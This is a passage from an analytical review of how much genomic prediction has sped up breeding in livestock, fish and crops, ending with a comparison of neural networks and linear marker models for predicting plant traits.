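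Van Eenennaam and colleagues explain why pig breeders have trouble judging breeding animals on several traits. Litter size has low heritability and shows only in adult sows, so breeders know little about a young boar's merit for it. They can measure most meat-quality traits only on a carcass. Breeding companies also keep their elite herds free of disease, so they cannot observe resistance there. Farmers fatten crosses between several pure lines, and a boar's ranking in the elite herd may not match the ranking of his crossbred offspring on ordinary farms.

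The published figures on pigs come mostly from companies. Rexroad and colleagues report that pig breeders improve their animals about 30% faster with genomic data, but here too the details are confidential. PIC, the pig-breeding business of the British company Genus, replaced pedigree relationships with genomic ones in 2012. Its *Maximizing genetic gain* puts the increase in its rate of progress at over 35%, worth $3 to $4 of extra profit per pig each year. If the generation interval and selection intensity stayed the same, accuracy must have risen by 35% too, for example from 0.45 to 0.61. That is plausible for traits that breeders previously predicted badly, but less so for growth, which they can measure on every candidate. PIC nevertheless claims the increase for all traits. It sells the pigs and does not describe how it calculated the figure.

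The rate has probably risen further since. According to Genus' *Our strategic framework*, the three-year average of the yearly improvement in customers' profit rose from $3.15 per pig in 2020 to $4.39 in 2024. Genus' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) puts it at $4.15. Genus credits a large elite herd, better genomic evaluation, more precise data collection and new traits. These figures do not isolate the effect of prediction, because adding a trait to a dollar index can raise the total even if the older traits improve no faster.

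Abdollahi-Arpanahi, Lourenco and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting genetic trends to understand breeding practices in livestock*, studied a commercial line of Landrace pigs, with pedigrees for 282,035 animals and genotypes for 32,856. They estimated the genetic progress of genotyped pigs born between 2015 and 2020 twice, once from pedigrees and trait records alone and once with DNA data added.

| Trait | Gain 2015–2020, without DNA data | Gain 2015–2020, with DNA data |
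|---|---|---|
| Daily growth | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Feed intake | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Birth weight | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The gains are in genetic standard deviations. Both columns describe the same pigs, so the gap between them is not the gain from genomic selection. It appears because a pedigree model cannot fully account for breeders choosing the best siblings by their DNA. Abdollahi-Arpanahi and colleagues use the date when the estimates separate, 2018 or 2019 depending on the method, to tell when genomic selection began to work. Birth weight, which the breeders did not select for directly, shows no gap. By 2020, genotyped pigs accounted for 94% of the gain in daily growth, although at most about a fifth of the pigs born each year were genotyped.

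Pig breeders expected genomic selection to improve litter size more than any other trait. In *Genomics-based selection for reproduction and adaptation in pigs*, Knol and Mathur put earlier progress at around half a piglet per sow per year and expected genomic selection to increase it very significantly. Danish results seem to show such an increase. According to 3tres3's *DanBred releases the report "Results for DanBred Pigs 2025"*, sows weaned nearly two more pigs a year after two years of breeding progress. But these are farm results from a different company, and they include any improvement in feeding and care.

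### Beef cattle and sheep: small and scattered records

Beef breeders can weigh a young bull themselves, so they never depended on progeny tests as dairy breeders did. They also have less data to train a model on. *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed* describes beef training populations as small and beef breeding values as less accurate than dairy ones. Combining data across countries and breeds would help, but beef cattle are a mixture of European and tropical types, and predictions transfer poorly between breeds. Many herds also use natural mating. A bull that runs with one herd has far fewer calves than a dairy bull whose semen goes to thousands of farms, so each record is less useful for predicting the merit of animals elsewhere.

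American Angus are the exception, with routine genomic evaluations since 2009 and more than 900,000 genotyped animals. *Trends in genetic diversity and the effect of inbreeding* (Lozada-Soto, Maltecca and colleagues, 2021) compared animals born in 2000–2009 with those born in 2010–2017. The average age of bulls' parents fell from 5.15 to 4.88 years, and that of cows' parents from 5.43 to 4.55. If selection differentials stayed the same, these shorter generation intervals would raise yearly genetic gain by about 12%. In Holsteins, shorter intervals nearly doubled it.

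The generation interval in Angus cattle stayed near five years even though they can have calves at about two years old. Lack of information was probably not the main reason, since breeders still used older parents when they had genomic evaluations. A cow has about one calf a year, and a rancher who has paid to rear her will usually keep her for several years. Genomic prediction can identify a good heifer early, but it does not make older cows less useful.

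Lozada-Soto and colleagues measured the ages of parents and the rate of inbreeding but not genetic gain. Better accuracy may have added to the 12%. They also found that inbreeding in cows has risen more slowly since 2010, the opposite of the trend in Holsteins, with no clear change in bulls. One explanation is that mass genotyping gave breeders more families to choose from. Another is that the few older animals that were genotyped may have been an unrepresentative elite. The earlier group contained 1,847 bulls and the later one 24,302.

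Sheep breeders have made less use of genomic selection. *Genomic selection strategies for the German Merino sheep breeding programme* (Martin, Pook and colleagues, 2024) reports that breeders of Germany's main sheep breed did not use it, and cites the high genetic diversity within and between sheep breeds as a limitation. The formula for accuracy implies that a diverse population needs more records. *Caprine and Ovine Genomic Selection* summarises a study of 4,237 Romney sheep in which accuracies for reproductive traits ranged from 0.16 to 0.52. The estimated gain could rise by up to 84%, but this is a potential increase rather than an observed one.

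*Increased genetic gains in sheep, beef and dairy breeding programs* uses simulations to estimate that genomic selection could increase genetic gain by 23% to 93% in programmes that use artificial insemination or natural mating, with the largest increases for traits that breeders measure late. A real flock would need a reference population good enough to match the simulated accuracy, and many breeds don't have one.

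### Farmed fish: telling siblings apart

Salmon families are so large that breeders can keep some siblings as breeding candidates and use the others for tests that a future parent cannot go through, such as slaughter or deliberate exposure to disease or parasites. Breeders cannot use pedigrees to rank the candidates within a family for traits measured this way, but they can use genetic markers, as with full brothers in cattle.

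*Economic optimization of full-sib test group size and genotyping effort* (Janssen, Saatkamp and colleagues, 2019) calculated the economic value of genomic selection in Atlantic salmon. It modelled a simplified version of the programme that the Norwegian company SalmoBreed ran until 2016, with 300 families in each year's class and 444,000 euros a year for testing. The tests exposed some siblings of the breeding candidates to sea lice and slaughtered others. Without DNA data, the best use of the budget gave a gain worth 351 euros per tonne of production per generation. Genomic selection raised this by 10%, to 386 euros. The generation interval was 3.7 years in both cases, so the yearly gain rose from 95 to 104 euros per tonne.

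Their accuracy formula shows why the increase is small. For a trait measured on m siblings:

accuracy² = 0.5m ÷ (m − 1 + 2/h²) + 0.5m ÷ (m + 4Me/h²)

The first term is the information the siblings' average gives about the whole family, and the second is the information markers give about differences within it. Neither can exceed 0.5. For the headed and gutted weight of the fish as a share of its whole weight, heritability is 0.54 and Me, the number of independent genome segments, is 37.5. With 16 siblings, the first term is 0.428 and the second only 0.027, so markers raise the accuracy from 0.65 to 0.67. Raising the second term to half its maximum would require measuring and genotyping 278 siblings per family. At the study's prices of 60 euros per slaughter test and 20 per genotype, that would cost about 2.7 million euros for 120 families, six times the whole budget.

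The 10% depends on several other assumptions. Janssen and colleagues used DNA to choose only males, and they think genotyping females too could increase the gain. To offset the cost of genotyping, the model assumed fewer fish were tested, 17 and 16 per family in the two tests instead of 22 and 19. It left out survival and did not calculate inbreeding. It also allowed fillets to become leaner. Keeping their fat content constant cut the gain from 386 to 242 euros, a far larger change than the 35 euros from genomic selection. Lowering prediction accuracy by 20% reduced the gain by only 3.3%. Much of the gain came from growth, which breeders can measure on the candidates themselves.

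An earlier simulation, *Testing strategies for genomic selection in aquaculture breeding programs*, found high gain and very low inbreeding, but testing or genotyping fewer fish to save money always reduced accuracy. Genotyping has since become cheaper. *Optimizing Low-Cost Genotyping and Imputation Strategies for Genomic Selection in Atlantic Salmon* estimates that genotyping parents at 5,000 markers and their offspring at 200, then inferring the offspring's remaining markers by computer, cuts the cost from $154,500 to $59,000 with almost no loss of accuracy. Rexroad and colleagues report that commercial breeders of rainbow trout and Atlantic salmon already use genomic selection.

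### The species compared

| Species | What breeders lacked | Generation interval, before → after | Change in yearly gain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy cattle (American Holstein) | Daughters' milk records | 7.1 → 2.2 years (fathers of bulls) | About doubled | Measured |
| Laying hens | Months of egg records | 56 → 28 weeks | About doubled for some traits, worse for saleable eggs | Measured in one experiment |
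| Meat chickens | Carcass traits of live birds | Little change likely | Not published | None public |
| Pigs | Litter size in boars, meat quality | 2–2.5 years before; little change expected | +30% to +35% | Company figures |
| Beef cattle (American Angus) | Little for growth | 5.3 → 4.7 years | About +12% from the interval alone | Calculated from measured intervals |
| Sheep | Traits measured late | Shorter in simulation | +23% to +93%, a range that includes cattle | Simulated |
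| Atlantic salmon | Differences between siblings | 3.7 → 3.7 years | +10% | Simulated |

The pattern fits the dairy explanation. Gains doubled, at least for some traits, in the two species in which breeders cut the generation interval by at least half, while gains in pigs and salmon rose by a third or less. Angus cattle complicate this explanation because their breeders had genomic predictions and could have used younger parents, but shortened the interval only slightly. Genomic prediction removes a bottleneck only if breeders also change which animals they mate and when.

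None of these species comes near a tenfold speed-up, the goal that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine set for livestock in 2018. Rexroad and colleagues credit genomic selection with up to a twofold increase and conclude that the remaining factor of five must come from other sources, possibly biotechnology, advanced reproductive methods, breeding that takes better account of local environments, and advances not yet identified.

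## Did genomic prediction speed up crop breeding?

Genomic prediction has probably sped up crop breeding in some programmes, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for dairy cattle. In computer simulations, genomic selection almost always beats conventional selection. In field experiments, it has sometimes won by a wide margin and sometimes only matched conventional selection. Few working programmes have published their rate of gain before and after adopting it. In the United States, where the big maize companies adopted it early, maize yields on farms have followed the same trend since the 1950s.

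Crop breeders had the idea of genomic prediction before cattle breeders did. According to Jennings (2025), *The ‘essence’ of genomic selection*, Rex Bernardo published the relationship-based form in 1994. The method spread only after 2007, when Bernardo and Jianming Yu published a paper on its prospects in maize.

Around that time the large maize companies were also changing how they made uniform lines. They had been self-pollinating plants for several generations and discarding poor ones along the way, but now they began to use doubled haploids. The breeder crosses a plant with a special line that causes some kernels to carry only one set of chromosomes, then treats these with a chemical that makes them copy the set. This produces a uniform line without years of self-pollination, but it skips the selection breeders did in those years, and most doubled haploids are poor. Yu thinks companies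 adopted genomic selection quickly because they needed a way to discard the poor ones. Commercial maize breeders therefore adopted prediction together with another method that shortens the cycle, so it is hard to attribute a change in yields to either one.

### Simulated breeding programmes

A deterministic simulation puts assumed values into the breeder's equation. A stochastic simulation creates virtual plants, each with its own DNA, and follows them through crossing, trials and selection. Breeders can run it hundreds of times to average out the effects of chance, whereas they usually run a field experiment only once. Vieira, Nogueira and Fritsche-Neto (2025), in *Optimizing the selection of quantitative traits in plant breeding using simulation*, review simulation studies and find that genomic selection raises gain by shortening cycles and improving the choice of parents, especially for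 traits with low heritability.

The speed-up from genomic selection depends heavily on its accuracy. If a conventional cycle takes four years with an accuracy of 0.8, and a genomic cycle takes one year with an accuracy of 0.5, then, all else being equal, the yearly gains are proportional to 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.20 and 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.50, so genomic selection is 2.5 times as fast. But if accuracy falls to 0.35 in the second genomic cycle and 0.20 in the third, and breeders then need a fourth year of field trials to retrain the model, the yearly gain becomes (0.50 + 0.35 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.26, and the advantage shrinks to about 30%. Such a decline is quite possible, since accuracy nearly halved within a single round in one of Polzer and colleagues' maize groups.

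Good stochastic simulations include this decline, but according to Vieira and colleagues, they often leave out errors in reading the markers, interactions between genes, and differences between environments. Many also select for one trait, whereas a real variety must combine yield, disease resistance and grain quality. Vieira and colleagues treat simulated gain as a theoretical maximum and say practical problems reduce it.

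Differences between environments would make conventional selection less accurate too, but I expect leaving them out to overstate the performance of genomic selection more. A breeder who tests lines in every cycle gets new measurements each time, whereas the unusual conditions of the two or three seasons used to train a model affect every later selection made with it.

Simulations also predict that genomic selection leaves less genetic variance for later breeding. *Strategies Using Genomic Selection to Increase Genetic Gain in Breeding Programs* simulates a wheat programme over 25 years. In one scenario, genomic selection left about 66% of the original genetic variance, compared with about 90% under phenotypic selection (choosing plants by their measured traits). The genetic standard deviation would then be 0.81 of its original size under genomic selection and 0.95 under phenotypic selection.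 At equal accuracy and intensity, a genomic cycle at the end of the 25 years would therefore gain about 14% less than a conventional one. *Evaluating genomic selection and speed breeding for Fusarium head blight resistance* finds the same trade-off, with more gain but less remaining variance, for resistance to a fungal disease of wheat.

### Experiments in the field

Three experiments selected crops by both methods and then grew the results side by side.

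| Experiment | Genomic cycles | Gain per genomic cycle | Genomic gain per year | Conventional selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize yield under drought | 3, in 8 populations | 0.086 t/ha | About 3 times the conventional rate | About 0.08 t/ha in total |
| Maize yield under attack by stem borers | 2, in 1 population | 0.63 t/ha | Roughly 0.3 t/ha | No gain in yield |
| Wheat resistance to stem rust | 2, each replicated twice | About 15% | About 15% | 42% in one two-year cycle |

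The drought experiment is the clearest success for genomic selection. Beyene, Semagn and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic gains in grain yield through genomic selection*, started with eight tropical maize populations, each descended from two parent lines and containing 148 to 300 families. They tested the families in dry and well-watered trials, read 191 to 286 DNA markers in each population, and crossed the best 10% of families with one another. In the next two rounds they chose parents by their DNA alone. The first of the three "genomic" cycles was therefore ordinary selection on trial results.

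Beyene and colleagues then grew every generation in four drought trials, alongside lines bred from the same populations by conventional pedigree selection. Hybrids from the third cycle yielded 7.3% (0.176 tonnes per hectare) more than hybrids from the conventional lines. At 0.086 tonnes per cycle, three cycles gained about 0.26 tonnes, so the conventional lines must have gained only about 0.08 tonnes over the starting populations. These percentages are relative to very low yields, about 2.4 tonnes per hectare for the conventional hybrids.

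Genomic selection can raise yield in some environments but not others. In a different maize population, it raised yield in fields infested with the parasitic weed *Striga* and under good conditions. Under drought, it did not raise yield, and it delayed flowering and made pollen shedding and silk emergence less synchronized.

The result for stem borers is harder to interpret. *Genomic versus phenotypic selection to improve corn borer resistance and grain yield* (Gesteiro, Ordás and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in north-western Spain, where larvae of the Mediterranean corn borer tunnel through maize stems. The researchers took 144 uniform lines from a single cross, read 130 DNA markers in each, and ran six selection programmes in parallel, three using trial results and three using DNA predictions. In each set of three, one programme selected for yield, one for short tunnels and one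 for both. Every programme kept the best 20 lines or families per cycle, and the researchers also picked groups of 20 at random as a control.

After one round, the random groups yielded 4.32 tonnes per hectare, against 5.37 for the original population, because breeding from only 20 parents causes inbreeding. Gesteiro and colleagues therefore measured progress from the lower figure. Two cycles at 0.63 tonnes each add up to 1.26 tonnes, only a little more than the 1.05 lost to inbreeding, and the final population did not yield significantly more than the original one.

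Selecting for yield by trial results did not raise yield, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to this method because the breeders judged yield by eye in the second cycle, scoring single self-pollinated plants from 1 to 9. The method did make the stems more resistant, shortening the tunnels by about 4 cm per cycle. Genomic selection for both traits made the tunnels 3.7 cm longer per cycle and left yield unchanged. Both methods took roughly two years per cycle, so the experiment compared how well they choose parents but did not test speed, which is supposed to be the main advantage of prediction.

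The wheat experiment did test speed. Breeders fitted two cycles of genomic selection into the two years that one cycle of field selection took, and selected equally hard with both methods. They trained the model on historical records and updated it before the second cycle. Resistance to stem rust, a fungal disease, rose by 31% (± 11) with genomic selection and by 42% (± 12) with field selection. These ranges overlap, so the two methods did equally well per year. The genomic populations lost significantly more genetic variance than the field-selected ones.

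The breeder's equation gives a likely reason for the tie. Each genomic cycle gained about 15%, a little over a third of the 42% from one field cycle. With equal selection intensity, this means the predictions were only a little over a third as accurate as the field scores, and halving the cycle length cannot make up for that. Breeders can also score stem rust well by looking at an infected plant, which made field selection hard to improve on.

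Another wheat experiment produced the largest absolute gains in yield. *Results from rapid-cycle recurrent genomic selection in spring bread wheat* reports a rise from 6.88 to 7.73 tonnes per hectare over three cycles, or 0.28 tonnes per cycle. Even if a cycle took two years, that would be about 2% a year, which is fast for wheat. But this gain is measured against the starting population, and there is no figure for the gain over conventional selection. Plant height and the dates of heading and maturity also changed, although nobody had selected for these traits.

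Most of these populations descend from only two parents, which makes prediction unusually easy. A single family has few independent genome segments (Me in the accuracy formula), perhaps 40. With 150 lines and a heritability of 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.81. If those lines came from many unrelated crosses with an Me of 2,000, the accuracy would be 0.19. A working programme makes dozens or hundreds of crosses a year, so a result from one family is a poor guide to what the whole programme would gain.

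### How much do markers improve predictions?

Prediction accuracy is much easier to measure than genetic gain, and crop scientists have published far more on it. CSA News' *Can Plant Breeding Ignore Genomic Selection?* (2024) describes how Montesinos-López and colleagues compared models with and without marker data in 14 sets of plant-breeding trials. The markers improved accuracy by about 46% on average, with improvements ranging from almost nothing in some datasets to more than 50% in others. The benefit depended on the quality of the marker data and on how closely the predicted plants were related to the reference population.

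Other things being equal, 46% more accuracy would mean 46% more gain. But a model without markers is a weak baseline, because it has little information about a line that nobody has grown. In practice, breeders choose between a prediction and a field trial of the line itself, and the trial is often more accurate.

### What working programmes have reported

Public programmes mostly use prediction to run fewer trials or to choose better among lines they already have. Since 2018, maize breeders at CIMMYT, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center in Mexico, have used a scheme in which they test half of their new lines and predict the performance of the other half. They hope eventually to drop the first year of yield trials. CIMMYT's wheat breeders have used predictions routinely since 2013, but for processing and end-use quality. Barley breeders at the University of Minnesota have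 used them since 2010 for yield, winter hardiness, malting quality and disease resistance.

Testing half the lines and predicting the rest cannot raise the gain much. Suppose a breeder with room to test 500 lines produces 1,000 and keeps the best 10. The share selected falls from 2% to 1%, and selection intensity rises by about 10%, from 2.42 to 2.67. The gain rises by less than that because predictions for the untested lines are less accurate than trial results. Dropping a year of trials could do more. Cutting a four-year cycle to three without losing accuracy would raise the yearly gain by a third.

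Breeders have measured gain in rice many times, but we can learn little about genomic selection from the measurements. Seck and colleagues reviewed 29 studies and found yield gains from 1.5 to 167.6 kg per hectare a year, with a mean of 36.3. A hundredfold range must reflect differences in method and growing conditions as well as in breeding. *110 years of rice breeding at LSU*, a study of Louisiana State University's programme, recommends using such estimates to check whether a single programme is still improving, but warns against using them to compare programmes.

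In Louisiana's rice breeding programme, gains were largest in the past 25 years. That period began before rice breeders had genomic selection, so the method cannot explain all of the increase. The study's estimates of what recent changes to the programme will add come from simulations. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) modernised its breeding of irrigated rice between 2013 and 2018. Such public programmes have adopted several methods at once, including faster generations, better trials and genomic prediction, so even a clear rise in gain would be hard to attribute to any one of them. *Accelerated breeding modernization*, a review of rice breeding, concludes that field validation of the simulated gains "remains limited".

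*Genomewide selection in rice (Oryza sativa L.) breeding* (2026) reports that a proposed scheme combining two rounds of genomic selection with rapid generation advance in the field gave 167% of the maximum gain from phenotypic selection and shortened the cycle by 15–28%. The gain figure is for a predictive ability of 0.80, which few programmes with many crosses and modest budgets could count on.

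Seed companies have the most experience with genomic prediction but publish the least about it. One exception is AQUAmax, a group of maize hybrids that Pioneer developed for the drier western part of the US Corn Belt. The breeders trained their models on several years of trials, some under controlled drought, and could use the predictions at every stage. According to Science Societies, the website of the American agronomy, crop and soil science societies, Messina and colleagues (2022) compared these hybrids with a control at various planting densities and found that they yielded more both with ample water and under drought. This shows that a company using genomic prediction bred better hybrids for dry land. Nobody ran a conventional programme alongside, so it is unknown how long the company would have needed without genomic prediction.

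### Did American maize yields speed up?

If companies had greatly accelerated maize breeding, one might expect to see it in national yields. They began adopting genomic selection in the late 2000s, so the better hybrids should have reached farmers' fields by about 2015.

The growth rate of American maize yields has changed only twice since records began in 1866. According to Purdue Extension's *Historical Corn Grain Yields In The U.S*, yields stayed near 26 bushels per acre (1.6 tonnes per hectare) until the mid-1930s, even though farmers were choosing which seed to save. When farmers switched to hybrids, yields began to rise by about 0.8 bushels per acre a year. Since the mid-1950s, with better hybrids, nitrogen fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, they have risen by about 1.9 bushels per acre a year. Purdue Extension's *Grain Yield Trend Lines* fits a line to 1996–2022 alone and also finds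 a rise of 1.9 bushels per acre a year.

More recent harvests don't suggest an acceleration either. Karlin (2025), an analyst for the farm news service DTN, noted that the record US corn yields of 2023 and 2024 were both below the 25-year trend. The 2025 yield set another record of 186.5 bushels per acre, 7.2 more than in 2024. Karlin (2026), in *Record 2025 US Corn Yield Reflects Good Conditions*, attributed it to a favourable season. The government's November forecast for the 2026 crop is lower, at 179.6 bushels per acre (DTN, *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA*, 2026).

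The choice of years can greatly change the measured rate of yield growth. Yields rose by 0.8 bushels a year between 2014 and 2024, but including the good 2025 season raises the rate to 1.4 bushels a year.

Whether such data would reveal faster breeding depends on how much of the yield trend comes from genetics. Suppose companies doubled their rate of genetic gain and the better hybrids reached farms from 2015. If genetics supplied 75% of the 1.9-bushel trend, the share estimated for European maize, doubling it would add 1.4 bushels a year, or 14 bushels by 2025, and analysts would almost certainly have noticed. If genetics supplied only 13%, as Rizzo and colleagues estimated for irrigated fields in Nebraska, doubling it would add 2.5 bushels over the whole decade. That is about a third of the difference between the 2024 and 2025 harvests, so it could have gone unnoticed.

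What we can learn from the national trend therefore depends on the size of the genetic share. Messina and colleagues attribute the performance of the AQUAmax hybrids to improved genetics and argue that other recent studies did not properly account for the contribution of hybrids.

Changes in farming could also hide a faster genetic gain. Much of the past rise in yield came from planting maize more densely. Karlin reports that ears per acre in the government's ten-state survey grew by an average of 236 a year from 2004 to 2014, but by only 24 a year from 2014 to 2024. If planting density has nearly stopped rising, better hybrids may have made up for part of the lost yield growth. Or yields may be levelling off, as Karlin suspects. Weather adds uncertainty, and so does the gradual spread of genomic prediction, since companies adopted it at different times and farmers don't all buy the newest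 hybrids.

Genetically modified maize shows that a technology can be worth a lot to farmers without changing the national yield trend. Farmers adopted it quickly from the mid-1990s, but the trend stayed the same. According to Purdue Extension, this is because the added genes protect a hybrid's yield from insects and weeds but do not raise its potential yield.

### A straight line may take more and more work

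The trend also doesn't show how much research it took. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the growth of American crop yields with spending on research to improve them. Yield growth stayed fairly steady for decades while research effort rose many times over. Research productivity, defined in the paper as the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell sharply.

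Steady growth in yields therefore took increasing research effort. If each year's gain takes 5% more research than the last, breeders must double their effort every 14 years to keep yields rising steadily. A more efficient breeding method could show up as steady yield growth that would otherwise have slowed, or as a research budget that grew more slowly than it would have without the method.

This argument is plausible but hard to test. We would see an unbroken trend whether genomic selection had offset a slowdown in breeding progress or had done nothing. Bloom and colleagues mostly studied years before companies used the method, so their results can't show which happened. Company records of cost and gain per breeding cycle could, but companies don't publish them.

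When yields rise in a straight line, their percentage growth also slows. A yearly gain of 1.9 bushels is only about 1.1% of a 180-bushel yield. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Genetic Gain through Genomic Selection*, cite estimates that annual growth in maize yields fell from 2.20% in 1960–1990 to 1.74% in 1990–2010, and may average 1.33% from 2010 to 2050.

### Why crops gained less than dairy cattle

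The biggest difference from dairy breeding is that crop breeders could already measure their candidates cheaply. Testing a dairy bull cost about 50,000 Canadian dollars. Breeders can measure a maize line's grain yield directly in a two-row plot, which costs about 14 US dollars, roughly the price of genotyping the line at a few thousand markers.

Crop breeders can also copy a uniform line as often as they like. If a single plot has a heritability of h², and the plots are independent, the accuracy of an average over n plots is:

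accuracy = √(n h² ÷ (1 + (n − 1) h²))

At a heritability of 0.3, one plot gives an accuracy of 0.55, four plots give 0.79 and ten give 0.90. Ten plots are therefore as accurate as a progeny test with 53 daughters, and they cost about $140 and take one season. The comparison somewhat favors crops, because ten plots in the same year share that year's weather, but the gap in cost is so large that correcting for this hardly matters.

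Prediction also has less waiting to remove in crops than in dairy cattle, where it saved breeders 39 months per cycle on the fastest timetable. Williamson and Leonelli (2022), in *Accelerating agriculture*, cite savings of two to five years for crops, but those apply to programmes that wait a long time before reusing their best lines as parents. Breeders can remove much of that delay without any DNA test by choosing parents straight after the first yield trial, as Cobb and colleagues advise. In a programme that already does this, prediction saves little more than the season of that trial. Shortening the plants' own generations, for example by growing them under long artificial days, is a separate way to save time.

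Xu and colleagues describe other differences between crops and livestock. One animal is worth far more than one plant, so its owner can afford a test that a plant breeder can't. Environments vary much more for crops than for dairy cows, whose owners can control their housing and feed. A model trained in one region may therefore predict poorly in another, and crop breeders need networks of trials to train the model and to register varieties.

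Crop breeding is also split into many small populations. American Holsteins form one huge population, so records on any of them help to predict the rest. Each crop has many breeding programmes with their own crosses, target regions and goals, and a reference population for one may be of little use to another. Pooling data helps where breeders agree to it. In hybrid wheat, a large combined dataset doubled the accuracy of yield predictions. Large seed companies can pool data among their own teams, and they pay 50–70% less for genotyping than a single programme in a poor country does. These advantages help to explain why they adopted genomic selection routinely while public programmes moved slowly.

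Plant breeders have an advantage over cattle breeders because they can produce thousands of candidates from a few crosses. If genotyping a candidate became much cheaper than testing it in a field plot, they could screen far more plants and raise selection intensity in ways cattle breeders can't. At present the two cost about the same, so the advantage is still mostly unrealized.

### Is genetic gain the right yardstick?

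Public breeding programmes increasingly have to prove their worth by their rate of genetic gain. Williamson and Leonelli, who study the philosophy and sociology of science, trace this to CGIAR, the international network of agricultural research centres that includes CIMMYT and IRRI, and to the Gates Foundation, one of its main funders. CGIAR aims for genetic gain of at least 1.5% a year. The foundation requires every breeding programme it funds to undergo an assessment that covers genetic gain. Cobb and colleagues have proposed judging individual breeders by their contribution to it.

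Williamson and Leonelli accept that genetic gain is useful but object to making it the main measure of success. Two programmes can report the same gain, one by shortening its breeding cycles and the other by testing its lines in a wider range of environments. The second may serve farmers better in a changing climate. Shortening the cycle is the easiest way to raise the figure, so a programme under pressure will tend to choose it. A CGIAR group on gender and breeding has likewise warned that demands for gains of about 2% a year can push breeders towards easier goals. Genetic gain also doesn't measure the diversity of crops on farms or whether farmers can get the new seed.

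The case for judging breeding by genetic gain is that the alternatives are worse. Farm yields also depend on the weather and the farmer's work, and a count of released varieties includes those that nobody plants. CIMMYT's *Breeding process assessment manual 1* (2020) treats genetic gain as a "high-level key performance indicator" for this reason. Dieng, Gardunia and colleagues (2024), in *Q&A*, a guide to measuring gain in sub-Saharan Africa, argue that regular measurement lets breeders check their strategies and decide where to spend money.

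I think genetic gain is the right measure of whether prediction sped up breeding, provided that each programme is compared with its own past. But it can mislead in two ways. Breeders who spend their effort keeping up with new strains of a disease may show little gain in yield, though their varieties would fail without that work. And if a programme calculates its gain from genomic predictions, inflated predictions will look like progress, as may have happened in the most recent dairy figures. Growing old and new lines in the same field, as the drought and rust experiments did, is slower, but it doesn't depend on the model being evaluated.

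## Do newer AI models predict better than the established statistics?

Newer AI models have so far predicted only slightly better than the established statistics. Neural networks and the linear marker model usually score about the same when tested on the same crop data, and neither is consistently better. A newer kind of AI model, which learns from the DNA of many species, may prove more useful for finding mutations worth editing than for ranking plants.

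### What the newer models add

The linear model gives each marker a fixed effect and adds the effects up. A neural network passes the marker counts through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and puts the total through a bent or curved function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. This function lets the effect of one marker depend on the others. Without it, the network reduces to an ordinary additive model, as Kusmec, Negus and Yu (2025) point out in *Critical evaluation of the theory and practice of feed-forward neural networks*. Deep learning uses networks with several layers.

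Breeders can also model such interactions without a network. The relationship method described earlier predicts a candidate's merit from the DNA it shares with measured plants, and a breeder can replace that measure of similarity with another, called a kernel. One common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

similarity of two lines = exp(−h × d² ÷ q)

Here d is the genetic distance between two lines, q is the median distance in the population, and h sets how fast similarity falls as distance grows. Close relatives count for much more than distant ones, so the predictions reflect the gene combinations that relatives share as well as each gene's separate effect. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

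A marker model gives each line one score, whatever the season. To predict how a line will perform in a particular place, researchers add data on soil, weather and farming practice, and let the genetic effects vary with these conditions. Kusmec and colleagues used 21 soil measurements and 19 weather and management variables.

DNA language models learn from genomes instead of trait records. They estimate how likely each of the four DNA letters is at a given position, based on the letters around it. After training on many species, a model gives a low probability to letters that evolution has rarely kept. Researchers can score a mutation by dividing the new letter's probability by the usual letter's and taking the logarithm of the result. A strongly negative score suggests the mutation is harmful. *Cross-species modeling of plant genomes at single-nucleotide resolution* (2025) introduced PlantCaduceus,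 which learned from 16 flowering plants. Its successor, described in *PlantCAD2* (2025), learned from 65. Protein language models do the same with amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

### Deep learning against the linear model

Montesinos-López, Montesinos-López and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets genomic selection*, compared a neural network with the linear model on 14 crop datasets of 318 to 1,403 lines each. They tuned the network for each dataset, trained both models on nine-tenths of the lines and predicted the other tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until they had predicted every line. The network's predictions correlated more strongly with the measured traits in 22 of 34 comparisons.

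The network's overall advantage was only about 2%, though. In the 29 comparisons for which Montesinos-López and colleagues give both scores, the average correlation was 0.505 for the network and 0.498 for the linear model. In the other five, all for wheat yield, the network did better by 1.4% to 8.9%. Across the datasets, the network's advantage seemed greater on the larger ones, although Montesinos-López and colleagues conclude that deep learning did especially well on smaller ones. The network beat the linear model in 11 of 12 comparisons in three yield-trial datasets of 775 to 964 lines, but in only 4 of 12 in the groundnut and rice datasets, which had about 320 lines each.

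Kusmec and colleagues ran a larger test, with 41,513 yield records from 3,101 maize hybrids. They trained 18 neural networks, tried up to 40 settings for each, and predicted yields in 16 trials left out of training. With marker data alone, the networks beat the linear model only slightly, and only with one way of summarising the markers. With soil and weather data added, nonlinear kernel models beat the networks in every comparison. Kusmec and colleagues also corrected two errors in an earlier study of the same data, one of them in the soil records. Their best kernel model had 12% lower prediction error than the best combination of models from that study's follow-up.

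Results in livestock are also mixed. *Artificial intelligence in animal breeding and genetics* (2026) leaves out simulations because researchers often design them in ways that favour AI. In real data, one network predicted pigs' lifetime number of litters better than linear models did. Another network made smaller errors but ranked the animals no better.

Researchers who propose a new model tend to report much larger gains. Pathak, Ahuja and de Sturler (2026), in *ResGene-T*, rearranged the markers of soybean, rice and sorghum plants into a stack of small images and fed them to a network designed for image recognition. They report improvements of 14.5% to 41.5% over seven other methods, and their model came first for seven of ten traits. But the best of the other methods was support vector regression, an older machine-learning method, which ranked above three published deep-learning models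 and so undercuts earlier claims of this kind. Their coding of the DNA also gives A and T the same number, and likewise G and C, so two uniform lines look identical at a marker where one has A and the other has T, or one has G and the other has C.

Prediction is easier when researchers choose the test plants at random, because the training data then usually include close relatives of those plants. *Genomic Selection Integrated with High-Throughput Phenotyping and Speed Breeding* (2026), a review of rice breeding, describes a network that beat several established methods in maize and eucalyptus. It warns that the comparison used a random split, which limits what the result can show about unrelated families or future breeding cycles, which breeders need to predict.

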